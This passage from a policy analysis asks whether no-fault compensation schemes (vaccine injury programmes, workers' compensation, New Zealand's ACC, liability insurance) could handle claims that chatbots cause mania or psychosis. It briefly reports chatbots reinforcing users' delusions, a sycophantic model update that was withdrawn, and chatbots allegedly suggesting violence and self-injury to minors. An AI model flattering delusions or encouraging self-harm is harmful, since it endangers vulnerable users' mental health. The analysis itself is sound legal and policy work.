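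The right to sue is narrower than it appears because of *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz, a baby, began having seizures within a day of a DTP shot in 1992. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, a month after HHS had removed her seizure disorder from the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the injuries presumed to be caused by each vaccine. The special master rejected the petition, and they sued the manufacturer, arguing that a safer design was available. The Supreme Court ruled that the 1986 law bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. A family can still sue over a badly made batch or a poor warning, but a manufacturer that followed the federal labelling rules has a strong defence.

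Most of the chatbot lawsuits are about design. A chatbot scheme that copied *Bruesewitz* would take away the families' main claim.

### Results since 1988

By 1 August 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The scheme had decided 26,670 of them and compensated 13,310, about half. It had paid out about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees. The success rate has risen, and 80% of petitions decided in the 2025 fiscal year ended in payment.

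Many of these payments provide little evidence about whether vaccines cause injuries. HRSA reports that about 60% of awards come from settlements in which HHS has not concluded that the vaccine was responsible. Pearlman's more recent figure is lower, at 691 of 1,452 compensated cases (48%). The scheme often pays because both sides prefer a compromise to a dispute over causation.

Congress wanted US vaccine injury claims decided within 240 days, but they take two to three years on average, according to HRSA. The law allows only eight special masters to decide these claims, and in September 2025 they had more than 3,400 petitions pending.

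The US programme is also expensive to run. In the 2025 fiscal year, petitioners received $143 million and their lawyers' fees and costs came to $64 million. KFF puts the trust fund's total spending that year at $314 million, some of which agencies later refunded, so only about half of the money reached injured people. One reason is that the average award fell from about $650,000 in 2012 to $138,000 in 2025 as the programme added milder shoulder injuries to its injury table, but lawyers' hours don't fall in proportion to awards.

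### The autism petitions

In the early 2000s, the scheme received claims from parents who alleged that the MMR vaccine, or a mercury-based preservative called thimerosal, had caused their children's autism. Most scientists rejected this theory. Petitions rose from 215 in the 2001 fiscal year to 2,592 in 2003, and more than 5,000 families eventually alleged a link to autism.

In 2002 the special masters grouped the petitions to hear the scientific evidence once. The families' lawyers argued two theories, one that MMR and thimerosal together caused autism and the other that thimerosal alone did. They chose three children as test cases for each theory.

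The table did not list autism, so the families had to meet the *Althen* test. For the first theory, they relied partly on laboratory reports of measles virus in the children's tissue. The government's expert on the laboratory technique testified that contamination had produced the results. The government also cited large population studies that found no more autism among vaccinated children than among others. Three special masters, writing separately, rejected the first theory in February 2009 and the second in March 2010. The Federal Circuit upheld the two decisions that were appealed to it.

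Most of the remaining petitions ended in the next two years, when the scheme dismissed 4,342 cases. Petitions of all types filed between 1999 and 2014 took an average of five and a half years to resolve, or three and a half excluding the autism cases. From 2011 to 2014 the scheme also paid $28 million in lawyers' fees and costs for dismissed petitions, most of which were autism cases.

One family in the group did receive compensation. The government conceded that vaccines had aggravated Hannah Poling's rare metabolic disorder and led to a brain injury with features of autism. Campaigners cited this as official proof that vaccines cause autism, a claim the government had not accepted. If a chatbot scheme paid early claims to avoid a dispute, people would probably treat those payments as proof that chatbots cause psychological harm.

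The special masters had good studies to rely on, and these clearly supported one conclusion. If a thousand users claimed today that a chatbot had made them manic, neither side would have comparable studies. The *Althen* test lets a claimant win without population studies, so results would depend heavily on which experts the special masters found convincing.

### Political pressure on the programme

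The theory that vaccines cause autism has returned, now with support inside the government. Kennedy, who has long argued for it, said in 2025 that he would overhaul the scheme. That September one of his advisers told an audience that an HHS team was looking for the best way to "capture" autism cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026). One option was to change the table. KFF Health News' *Inside the High-Stakes Battle Over Vaccine Injury Compensation* reports that Kennedy has suggested broadening the definitions of two brain conditions so that autism cases could qualify.

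In March 2026 the Informed Consent Action Network, an anti-vaccine group, asked HHS to add more than 300 injuries to the vaccine injury table and threatened to sue if it did not. Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries to US Vaccine* (2026) reports that the table then listed 47. A group of legal scholars replied that the petition's evidence fell far short of justifying the change, according to George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026).

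The trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025. If an autism award averaged $1 million, a modest sum for lifelong care, the fund would run out after 4,660 awards, fewer than the number of families who claimed last time.

Changes to the vaccine schedule could also affect who can claim. In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending six vaccines, including flu, for all children. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) notes that HHS might use this to argue that flu vaccines no longer belong in the scheme, although its power to remove a vaccine is unclear. If they were removed, most current petitioners would have to sue instead. A court put the new schedule on hold in March, and the government appealed. HHS had not officially changed the Vaccine Injury Table by early May.

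### The Covid-19 and British schemes

Americans who blame a Covid-19 vaccine for an injury must use a different programme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which Congress created in 2005 for health emergencies. HHS staff decide the claims, and no court can review their decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* explains that claimants usually have one year from the vaccination to apply. If the injury is not on an official table, they need "compelling" evidence that the vaccine directly caused it. The programme does not pay for suffering or lawyers' fees.

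HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that the programme had decided 8,004 claims by June 2026 and found 149 eligible, or 1.9%. Of the 7,855 refusals, 3,081 were for missing medical records and 2,673 for late filing. Only 1,682 were for failure to prove a covered injury, so the strict standard of proof only partly explains the low eligibility rate. Someone recovering from psychosis would find it especially hard to gather records and file on time.

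Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports that HHS planned to propose a table for Covid-19 vaccines in November 2026.

The United Kingdom's Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme dates from 1979 and pays a single tax-free sum of £120,000. NHSBSA, the NHS agency that runs it, sets out the rules in *Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme COVID-19 claim volumes and outcomes*. A doctor must find that the vaccine more likely than not caused the disability, and that the person is at least 60% disabled, which is roughly equivalent to losing a hand. Someone who can never work again gets the same payment as someone who just meets the threshold. Claimants can ask for a new assessment as often as they like, appeal to a tribunal, and still sue.

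| | VICP | CICP | UK scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof without a table entry | More likely than not | Compelling evidence | More likely than not |
| Payment | Losses, plus up to $250,000 for suffering | Medical costs, lost income, death benefit | £120,000 |
| Right to sue | After the scheme, with limits | Almost none | Yes |
| Results | 13,310 of 26,670 decided claims | 149 of 8,004 decided claims | 246 awards, about 22,000 applications |

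The British figures are for Covid-19 vaccines only and come from two parliamentary answers by the health minister Ashley Dalton. *Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* (2026) covers applications up to October 2025, some of which were still undecided, and *Coronavirus* (2026) covers awards up to December 2025.

The UK's Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2026 that the country's vaccine compensation scheme needed urgent reform. It recommended a maximum payment of at least £200,000, rising with inflation, and payments based on the degree of harm, according to Garden Court North Chambers. Cedar News' *Covid vaccine compensation scheme set for overhaul after Inquiry criticism* (2026) reports that ministers promised changes in October.

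### A sample entry for chatbots

An injury table suits vaccines better than chatbots because a vaccination happens on one day, and someone records the date and the product. Chat logs are more detailed, but the company controls them, and users can delete chats or divide their time between several products.

The time window is a bigger problem. A four-hour window admits very few coincidental cases, because hardly anyone falls ill by chance in any given four hours. A ten-week window is 420 times as long, so it would admit about 420 times as many people who would have fallen ill anyway.

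Chatbots also change every few months. Frequent updates need not rule out a table, since one entry covers all flu vaccines and manufacturers update those almost every year. But different flu vaccines carry similar risks, whereas Peart and colleagues found that some chatbots respond to signs of illness far better than others. A single entry for chatbots would therefore treat very different products alike.

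Finally, governments recommend vaccines. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* argues that the state must support people whom vaccines injure because it asks people to get vaccinated partly to protect others. No government asks people to confide in a chatbot, so a chatbot scheme would need another justification, most likely that the companies profit from the conversations and can spread the cost.

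Here is what an entry might look like:

| Element | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A hospital admission for mania or psychosis, which a psychiatrist has confirmed |
| Minimum exposure | 50 hours of conversation with one company's chatbots in 30 days |
| Time window | First symptom after the 50th hour and within 14 days of the last conversation |
| Exclusions | An earlier episode of mania or psychosis, or a drug or other illness that explains this one |
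| Missing logs | If the company can't produce them, the claimant's account of her use stands |

The 50 hours and 14 days are guesses. Researchers can estimate how soon nerve damage follows a flu shot, but nobody has measured how long a user must talk to a chatbot before the risk of mania rises, or whether it rises at all. The hospital admission requirement replaces the VICP's severity rule, which would reject most people with mania because they recover within six months and don't need surgery.

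If Dana talks to her chatbot for three hours a night, she passes 50 hours on the 17th night. Her diagnosis qualifies, and so does the timing if her symptoms began in the fifth week. She still does not get the presumption of causation, because she has bipolar disorder and has had episodes before.

The exclusion seems harsh, but removing it would be expensive. Suppose 100,000 heavy users have bipolar disorder and 10% of them would have an episode in any ten-week period even if they never used a chatbot. The scheme would then owe money to 10,000 people whom no chatbot had harmed. At $150,000 each, that is $1.5 billion for ten weeks.

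Dana could still file an off-table claim. Her medical theory would be the proposed delusional feedback loop, and the timing fits. Proof of a logical sequence of cause and effect would depend on her chat logs and her psychiatrist's evidence, as it would in court. But the vaccine law also compensates people if a vaccine made an existing illness significantly worse, and a chatbot law could do the same.

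If she won and had no health insurance, she would receive the full $150,000, with no reduction for her own fault and no lawyer's fee to pay. If a California jury valued her claim at $120,000, she would keep $72,000 after a 40% fee. She might wait just as long, though, since a contested petition can take several years.

### For and against a table

The best argument for a table is that it would reach people who will never sue. Someone with a first episode of psychosis, a hospital record and 200 hours of logs could claim without proving that the product was defective. She would still have to show her medical records to government reviewers, but nobody would question her friends or cross-examine her about her beliefs. Lawyers would take small claims because the scheme would pay them by the hour. Each petition would also add a documented case to a subject that needs more of them.

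An injury table, however, would presume that chatbots cause psychosis, although researchers have not settled whether they do. By one estimate, about 360 of the heaviest chatbot users in their twenties would develop a first psychosis each year for unrelated reasons. If heavy use raised the risk by half, 540 people would qualify each year, and chatbots would have caused 180 of the illnesses. At $150,000 each, the scheme would spend $81 million, two-thirds of it on people whom chatbots had not harmed. If heavy use had no effect, the scheme would still spend $54 million a year, all of it on people whose illness had other causes.

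The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has compensated 1,274 petitions over DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Many were for seizures and brain damage. In 2006, researchers tested 14 people whose brain damage had been blamed on a whooping cough vaccine and found that 11 had a mutation in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. The vaccine may have triggered these 11 people's first seizures, but they would very probably have become ill without it.

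The argument that overpaying sick children was justified to keep vaccines on the market doesn't apply to chatbots. Vaccine makers were leaving the market in the 1980s, whereas OpenAI faces a few dozen injury suits and is not about to stop selling ChatGPT. Regulators also check vaccines for safety before release, but no American agency checks general chatbots for psychological safety. A liability shield like the one in *Bruesewitz* would therefore remove one of the few pressures on companies to make their products safer, even if a per-user levy paid for the awards.

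The VICP's procedure would suit claims about conversational AI better than its injury table would. A legislature could appoint special masters with psychiatric advisers, require companies to hand over logs, pay claimants' lawyers and apply something like the *Althen* test. Claimants could still reject the result and sue over design. The table could stay empty until someone has compared linked chat logs and hospital records for enough users to estimate a relative risk. Until then the scheme would be slow, and two special masters might decide similar claims differently, but people like Dana could bring claims that no lawyer would accept today.

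## Workers' compensation and accident schemes for mental injury

Australia's workers' compensation schemes accept more claims for mental illness in a year than the American vaccine programme has compensated in nearly four decades. Workers' compensation is the oldest and largest kind of no-fault scheme, and it has long had to decide which mental illnesses to cover. Few chatbot users could claim under it, since most aren't at work when they use a chatbot. But its costs and disputes are probably the best evidence of those a no-fault scheme for psychological harm would face.

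### The bargain

In the nineteenth century, a worker who lost a hand in a machine could sue his employer for negligence, but he usually failed. The employer could win by showing that the worker had been careless too, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had known the risks when he took the job. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, Britain made employers pay without proof of fault in 1897, and most American states passed similar laws between 1911 and 1920.

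Workers' compensation is the exclusive remedy under the American laws, so workers give up the right to sue their employer. In return, they get payments that are smaller than a jury might award but come sooner and far more often. Employers pay for many more injuries, but they can predict the cost and insure against it.

An American worker reports the injury to the employer, whose insurer accepts or disputes the claim. If the insurer accepts it, the first payment usually arrives within a few weeks. If the insurer disputes it, an administrative judge decides, without a jury. The insurer pays for medical treatment, usually two-thirds of lost wages up to a weekly maximum, and a further sum for any permanent disability. It pays nothing for suffering. Employers fund this through premiums that depend on their payroll, the danger of their industry and often their own claims record.

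The exclusive remedy protects only the employer. A worker whose hand is crushed by a badly designed press can collect workers' compensation and also sue the company that made the press. If he wins, the insurer can take back what it paid him. Most states also let a worker sue an employer who injured him on purpose.

### Mental illness without a physical injury

Workers' compensation originally dealt with deaths from physical injuries, according to a presentation by the law professor Michael Duff (2024). As more injured workers survived, the schemes spent more on wages and medical care. Mental illness came later, and lawyers divide the claims into three classes:

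- Physical-mental: a roofer breaks his back in a fall and becomes depressed.
- Mental-physical: an air traffic controller has a heart attack after two planes nearly collide.
- Mental-mental: a bank teller develops post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after a robbery in which nobody touched her.

American states generally cover physical-mental claims, and most cover at least some mental-physical claims. They disagree about mental-mental claims, which would include nearly every chatbot injury at work. The Workers Compensation Research Institute's *Presumption Laws and PTSD* reports that more than 30 states now cover some mental injuries without a physical injury. The Connecticut General Assembly (2023) found nine states that generally refuse such claims from everyone except first responders, such as police officers and firefighters. They are Florida, Idaho, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Texas,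 Virginia, Washington, West Virginia and Wyoming. In Minnesota, PTSD is the only mental illness that qualifies without a physical injury, according to the state's Department of Labor and Industry.

Legislators shared the courts' worries about emotional harm, and they also worried that a no-fault scheme would have to cover unhappiness at work. In a lawsuit, the worker has to prove that the employer was careless, which rules out most such claims. A no-fault scheme doesn't require that proof, so its coverage depends almost entirely on how the law defines the injury.

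Nearly one in four American adults has a mental illness in a given year, which is about 230 people at an employer with 1,000 staff. If one in five of them filed a claim blaming the job, that would be 46 claims, about twice the total number of injuries and illnesses that an average American employer of that size records.

### Unusual stress and special presumptions

Many states ask whether a worker's stress was out of the ordinary, to separate illness caused by work from illness that merely appeared during a job. Arizona pays only if the worker faced "unusual, unexpected, or extraordinary" stress. Claims Journal's *Psychological Injuries in Workers’ Comp* (2025) describes how the state's Supreme Court applied this test to Timothy Matthews, a Tucson police officer who developed PTSD after responding to a suicide. The court refused his claim because violent incidents are a normal part of police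 work.

This test gives the least protection to people with the most distressing jobs, since an accountant who saw the same death in her office would probably have qualified.

California requires a stronger link to work for psychiatric injuries than for most physical ones. For most physical injuries, work only has to be a contributing cause, even a small one, but for a psychiatric injury, events at work must account for more than half of all the causes combined. The worker must also normally have held the job for at least six months.

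Legislatures have dealt with cases like Matthews's mainly by making exceptions for first responders. California, Maine, Oregon and Vermont presume that a first responder's PTSD came from the job, according to the Connecticut survey. Once a psychiatrist or psychologist diagnoses it, the employer has to prove that work did not cause it. Minnesota has had a similar presumption since 2019, and Alaska added one in 2024. Arizona and Oklahoma also passed laws that year covering PTSD in some first responders, but without a presumption, as Duff reports. Washington's presumption applies only to those with at least ten years in the job, according to LexisNexis (2019).

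LexisNexis points out that teachers, bartenders and truck drivers get no such help, although some of them also witness shootings and fatal crashes. First responders' sympathetic stories and strong unions probably explain part of the difference. A better reason for it is that first responders encounter traumatic events so often that, when one of them has PTSD, the job is very likely to be the cause.

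A doctor can diagnose PTSD only in someone who has been exposed to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, so the diagnosis already indicates a type of cause, whereas a diagnosis of mania or psychosis doesn't. A legislature that copied the PTSD presumption for users of conversational AI who become manic would therefore be presuming much more about the cause than the states presume for police officers.

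### Australia's experience

Australia has covered mental-mental claims for decades, including claims by office workers who blame bullying or overwork. Each state and territory runs its own scheme, and Safe Work Australia collects the national figures. Its *Key Work Health and Safety Statistics Australia 2025* (2025) covers serious claims, meaning those with at least a week off work.

| | Mental health conditions | All serious claims |
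|---|---|---|
| Claims, 2023–24 | 17,600 | 146,700 |
| Median time off work, 2022–23 | 35.7 weeks | 7.4 weeks |
| Median compensation, 2022–23 | A$67,400 | A$16,300 |

These claims are common for a compensation scheme but rare among workers, at a little over one per 1,000 jobs a year. The most common causes of mental stress claims were harassment or bullying (33%), work pressure (24%) and exposure to violence and harassment (16%).

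Mental health claims rose by 161% in ten years, while all other serious claims rose by about 26%. These figures can't show whether jobs became more harmful or workers became more willing to seek a diagnosis and claim. Growth has slowed recently. *Workplace deaths hit highest level since 2012 as 222 workers killed* (Campbell, 2026) summarises Safe Work Australia's 2026 figures, which include 17,900 mental health claims in 2024–25, or 12.2% of the total.

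Many injured Australian workers don't claim compensation, even though they don't have to prove fault. In a government survey for 2021–22, 30.5% of people with a work-related injury or illness received workers' compensation. The others often went without because their injury was minor, but about 42% of people who were off work for more than ten days or never went back also received nothing. A no-fault scheme for chatbot users would probably miss a larger share, because users have no employer to tell them it exists.

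The cost is clearest in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state. The state's treasurer reported in the *Workers Compensation Ministerial Statement* that psychological claims were 12% of all claims but 38% of the cost, so the average psychological claim cost about four and a half times as much as the average for other claims. The average cost of a psychological claim roughly doubled in five years, from A$146,000 in 2019–20 to A$288,542 in 2024–25.

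The treasurer also reported that 88% of workers with physical injuries were back at work within 13 weeks, while 40% of those with psychological injuries were still off after a year. Mental illness can be slow to improve, but the claims themselves probably cause some of the delay. A worker who blames a bullying manager has to go back to that manager, often after months of arguing with the employer's insurer about what happened. A chatbot user like Dana could return to a job that had nothing to do with her illness, so her claim might cost less.

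### Tighter rules in Victoria and New South Wales

Victoria changed its rules first. Since March 2024, workers there have qualified for compensation only if they have a diagnosed mental disorder that causes significant dysfunction and was predominantly caused by work. Stress or burnout from events typical of the job doesn't qualify, except in jobs that routinely involve traumatic events. Weekly payments also stop after 130 weeks (two and a half years) unless the worker cannot work and has a permanent impairment of more than 20%, which is a doctor's estimate of how much overall function the person has permanently lost.

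New South Wales followed on 1 July 2026. Its new rules, set out in the Personal Injury Commission's *Workers compensation changes to commence 1 July 2026* (2026), require that one or more "relevant events" caused the illness and that work was the main contributing factor. The events include violence, serious crime, witnessing a traumatic incident, bullying, sexual or racial harassment, and excessive work demands. If the employer's reasonable management, such as a fair performance review, was the significant cause, the worker receives no compensation. These requirements don't apply to police officers, paramedics or firefighters.

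In New South Wales, a worker with a psychological injury now needs a permanent impairment of at least 25% to receive weekly payments beyond 130 weeks. This threshold will rise to 28% for claims from July 2029. It was previously 15%, according to HSF Kramer's *Australia NSW workers compensation reforms now in force* (2026). Healthed's *NSW psychological injury reforms*, a guide for doctors, reports that 1,514 workers with psychological injuries had an impairment of 15% or more in 2024–25, but only 88 reached 25%. About 94% of those who met the old threshold would therefore not qualify under the new one. Workers with an impairment of 21% or more can get up to another year of reduced payments, and the threshold for a lump sum remains 15%.

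The state acted for financial reasons. The treasurer had warned that the fund for private employers held 85 cents for every dollar it would need to care for injured workers. He also expected premiums to rise by 36% over three years, even for an employer with no claims. HSF Kramer reports that the state has instead frozen average premiums for two years. Much of the money saved comes from people who are still too ill to work and will now rely on their own savings, relatives or welfare payments.

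One part of the reform helps claimants. An insurer has 42 days to decide a claim about bullying, harassment or excessive work demands, but it must start weekly payments within seven days and pay for up to A$7,500 of treatment in the meantime. A no-fault fund for chatbot injuries could do the same, so that someone just out of a psychiatric hospital can pay for rent and therapy while the fund's doctors review her chat logs.

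The list of events would be harder to copy. SIRA, the state's regulator, explains in *For medical or health providers* that general work pressure does not qualify on its own, so the claimant has to identify a specific event. That requirement suits a robbery, but a case like Dana's involves ten weeks of conversation, possibly with no single message that would alarm a stranger.

### New Zealand's scheme for everyone

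New Zealand has gone further than any other country in replacing lawsuits with no-fault payments. In 1967 a royal commission led by the judge Owen Woodhouse recommended covering everyone injured, whether at work, on the road or at home. The scheme began in 1974, and a public agency, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), now runs it.

Employers and workers pay levies on earnings, motorists pay through petrol and vehicle licences, and the government pays for people without jobs. ACC pays for treatment and 80% of lost earnings. People with a covered injury cannot sue for compensation but can still sue for exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct.

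New Zealand's accident scheme originally covered mental injury much more broadly. According to Pundit's *Questioning the government’s “ACC is about physical injuries” narrative*, a government worried about the cost narrowed the cover in the 1990s to mental injuries that followed a physical injury or a sexual assault. A later government added traumatic events at work in 2008. The New Zealand Court of Appeal (2025) confirmed that, outside sexual crimes and work events, the scheme covers a mental injury only if the person's own physical injury caused it. In each case, ACC's *Cover for mental injury policy* also requires a qualified assessor to diagnose a clinically significant condition.

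All three routes would exclude most chatbot injuries:

- Physical injury. Someone who becomes delusional after weeks of conversation usually has no physical injury. Relatives don't qualify either, because Community Law's *Mental injuries sometimes covered* explains that the scheme doesn't cover mental harm from another person's physical injuries.
- Sexual crime. The statute, as quoted in *Accident Compensation Corporation v D* (2023), requires an act "performed by another person" that fits the description of a listed offence. A chatbot that sends sexual messages to a child is not a person, so a claim would probably fail unless a human was also involved.
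- Traumatic event at work. ACC's *Work related mental injury policy* requires a single, sudden event and rules out stress that builds up gradually. ACC's *Complex cover mental injury quick guide* adds that the event must be likely to cause shock, horror or extreme distress to most people.

The boundaries can produce odd results. If Dana lived in Auckland and broke her ankle while running from imaginary pursuers, ACC would pay for treating the ankle and 80% of her wages while it healed, but nothing for the delusions.

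But because the scheme doesn't cover Dana's delusions, it doesn't stop her from suing over them. New Zealand's Court of Appeal accepted this reasoning in *Queenstown Lakes District Council v Palmer* (1998), when it let a man sue over the mental injury he suffered after watching his wife die in a rafting accident. Dana would face much the same problems of proof as in California, and New Zealand has far fewer lawsuits of this kind and much smaller awards.

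A user who survives an act of self-harm may be worse off. Self-harm usually causes a physical injury, which the scheme covers in principle, but ACC generally pays only for treatment of deliberate self-injury unless it resulted from a mental injury the scheme already covers. The bar on suing probably applies even when ACC refuses other payments, so the user could lose the right to compensation from the company and receive only treatment.

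New Zealand could add a fourth route to compensation, for mental injuries caused by consumer products, and fund it with a levy on chatbot companies. It would still have to decide whether to bar lawsuits and whether to pay people whose illness had several causes. When the country debated these questions before, it narrowed the scheme.

### Content moderators and data workers

Some workers are injured by making chatbots and social media safer. Content moderators watch videos of murder and child abuse to decide whether a platform should remove them. Data workers read and label similar material so that AI models learn not to produce it. In 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI and taken home less than $2 an hour.

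In 2018 Selena Scola, a former moderator in California, sued Facebook, alleging that the work had given her PTSD. Facebook settled in May 2020 for $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former moderators who had worked in California, Arizona, Texas or Florida since 2015. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could seek up to $50,000 more if they could show further losses. Facebook also agreed to provide counselling and to change its moderation tools, for example by muting videos by default.

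The average was about $4,600 per moderator before legal fees, enough for some therapy but not for a year out of work. But the moderators did not have to prove in court that the job had made them ill, and workers' compensation might have paid them nothing. Connecticut lists Florida and Texas among the states that generally refuse mental-mental claims. In Arizona, an insurer could have argued that disturbing videos are as normal for a moderator as violence is for a police officer. In California, work would have had to account for more than half of the illness.

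The moderators could sue Facebook because they worked for contractors such as Accenture and Cognizant. The exclusive remedy rule protected those contractors but not Facebook, which controlled much of the work and the software. If Facebook had employed the moderators directly, it would have had a strong argument that workers' compensation was their only remedy.

In January 2024 a court in Barcelona classed a Facebook moderator's mental illness as a work accident, which entitled him to higher benefits under Spain's social insurance. New South Wales now lists "vicarious trauma" among its relevant events. *What the NSW Workers Compensation Reforms Mean for You* (2026), a guide from the therapists' association PACFA, describes this as repeated exposure to other people's trauma at work. That fits moderators better than any other event on the list. New Zealand would probably refuse them, because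 its rules for traumatic events at work require the worker to be physically close to the event and specifically exclude seeing it on a screen.

Many data workers are not covered by any scheme because companies hire them as freelancers or through contractors in poorer countries. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a doctor had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya who were suing Facebook's owner, Meta, and its contractors. Like Scola, they are relying on the courts. Moderators' claims have an advantage over those of chatbot users, because PTSD after months of watching violence is a well-documented illness with an obvious cause.

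### Dana's employer supplies the chatbot

Suppose Dana works night shifts answering customers' messages for an online shop, and her employer gives its staff an AI assistant built on a commercial model. Between customers she talks to it for hours about her life, and after ten weeks she goes into hospital with delusions.

If her claim succeeded, the employer's insurer would pay the $60,000 for her treatment and two-thirds of her $40,000 in lost wages, or $26,700. The total would be about $86,700, or 58% of her $150,000 loss. She would get nothing for her suffering, and the state's weekly maximum might reduce the wage payments. But she would not have to prove a defect or carelessness, and ignoring advice to sleep would not reduce her payment.

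She would first have to show that the injury arose from her work. Her employer's insurer would argue that the late-night conversations were personal, like phoning a friend during a shift. She could answer that the employer supplied the tool, kept it available all night and let staff use it freely. Her argument would be much stronger if the employer had encouraged staff to use the assistant for stress, as some employers do.

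Then the mental injury rule where she works would apply.

| Place | Rule | Likely result for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Generally no mental-mental claims, except by first responders | Nothing |
| Minnesota | PTSD only | Nothing, because she has mania |
| Arizona | Unusual, unexpected or extraordinary stress | Uncertain |
| California | Work must be more than half the cause | Nothing, unless her doctor puts most of the blame on the chatbot |
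| New South Wales | A listed event must be the cause | Probably nothing |
| New Zealand | A single, sudden event at work | Nothing |

Arizona's rule may suit her best, because office workers now routinely talk to software but it doesn't ordinarily tell them they have a secret mission. In California, her claim would fail if a psychiatrist attributed 45% of her episode to the chatbot and 55% to her bipolar disorder. If the chatbot's share were 51%, the insurer would owe her the treatment and wage payments in full. California insurers must pay for up to $10,000 of treatment while they decide whether to accept a claim.

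If the insurer refused, she might not be able to sue the employer either. California's Supreme Court held in *Livitsanos v. Superior Court* (1992) that the exclusive remedy rule can bar a claim for emotional distress from ordinary working conditions even when workers' compensation pays nothing for it. A legislature that replaced chatbot lawsuits with a narrow no-fault scheme could also leave users without compensation or the right to sue.

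Dana could still sue the company that made the model, because it isn't her employer. Suppose she collected the $86,700, then won $120,000 from that company and paid her lawyer 40%. In many states the insurer would take back what it had paid, less its share of the legal fee. She would keep 60% of the remaining $33,300, or about $20,000, for a total of roughly $106,700. If she had worked for the model's maker and become ill while testing it, she would usually have had no separate company to sue.

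## Insurance, industry levies and the incentive to build safely

Workers' compensation can pay within weeks because the law makes employers buy insurance before anyone gets hurt. No law requires the same of chatbot companies. If Dana won $120,000, OpenAI could pay her out of cash, but a ten-person start-up with a companion app would probably need its insurer to pay, and insurers have been rewriting their policies to avoid covering such claims.

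### Policies that might cover a claim

*Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes three kinds of policy that software and media companies hold. Each has a gap that would leave a chatbot claim uncovered.

| Policy | What it normally covers | Why the insurer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Bodily injury and property damage from an accident | The company designed the chatbot deliberately |
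| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses when software fails | It often excludes bodily injury, including emotional distress |
| Media liability | Defamation, invasion of privacy and similar harm | The family is suing over the product's design, not over publishing |

Media policies often cover mental and emotional harm. But lawyers for the families avoid suing over what a company published, because of Section 230 and the First Amendment, so the insurer can argue that the policy doesn't apply because nobody has accused the company of publishing anything.

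General liability insurance fits these claims best. A standard policy covers sickness as well as physical injury, so it should cover a death by suicide. Most courts don't treat distress alone as bodily injury, and a manic episode that needed hospital care might or might not qualify. Living claimants, who do worst under the emotional-harm rule, would therefore also be the least likely to have their claims covered by the company's insurance.

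In *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, Texas families alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had suggested violence and self-injury to minors. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that the families sued for strict liability and negligence, and also sued Google as a supplier of the technology. No insurer appears to have gone to court over the case, though people sometimes describe it as an insurance dispute. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risks and Insurance* (National Law Review, 2025) used it to argue that general liability policies should cover such suits unless they specifically exclude AI. The terms of Character.AI's settlements are secret, so they don't show whether an insurer contributed.

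### The ruling against Meta

A liability insurer must normally pay for a company's lawyers when someone sues, and pay the settlement or verdict if the policy covers the loss. The duty to pay for lawyers is broader, because it applies whenever the lawsuit might be covered.

In February 2026 a Delaware court, applying California law, ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to pay for its defense in thousands of suits over social media addiction. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026), Judge Rennie wrote that the complaints described "deliberate acts rather than accidents", even when they alleged only negligence. The ruling did not decide whether the insurers must pay any eventual verdicts.

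Barnes & Thornburg criticises this reasoning. Most courts accept that a deliberate act can cause an accident if nobody expected or wanted the harm, and every manufacturer designs its products on purpose. If deliberate design ruled out an accident, product liability cover would be nearly worthless.

Meta has asked the Delaware Supreme Court to reverse the decision (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling*, 2026). The same article puts the possible cost of the suits to social media companies at up to $400 billion. Google won the right to argue its own coverage dispute in California, away from the judge who ruled against Meta (Law360, *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*). Insurers are also starting to make the argument outside social media (Recamara, *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, 2026). In January an insurer asked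 an Arkansas federal court to declare that it need not defend a company accused of addicting a child to video games (Mealey's, *Insurer Disputes Coverage For Suit Seeking Damages For Minor's Video Game Addiction*, 2026).

Chatbot companies can argue more plausibly than Meta that the harm was accidental. Infinite scroll worked as Meta designed it, whereas a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions does so because of how training shaped it, and its maker may have tried to prevent it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too sycophantic, which looks much more like an accident. But if a complaint alleges that the company tuned its chatbot for engagement, the insurer can cite the Meta ruling. Alleging deliberate design helps the families' lawyers overcome the free speech defence and may bring punitive damages, but it may also lead the insurer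 to refuse cover, and insurers generally can't pay punitive damages in California anyway. Against a start-up, a family might do better to allege only carelessness.

### AI exclusions

A company can also lose cover because its policy excludes AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from a general liability policy. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to separate policies for products. The exclusions define generative AI as any machine-based system that learns from data and can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by the Big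 "I", a trade association of insurance agents. That definition includes every chatbot in the lawsuits.

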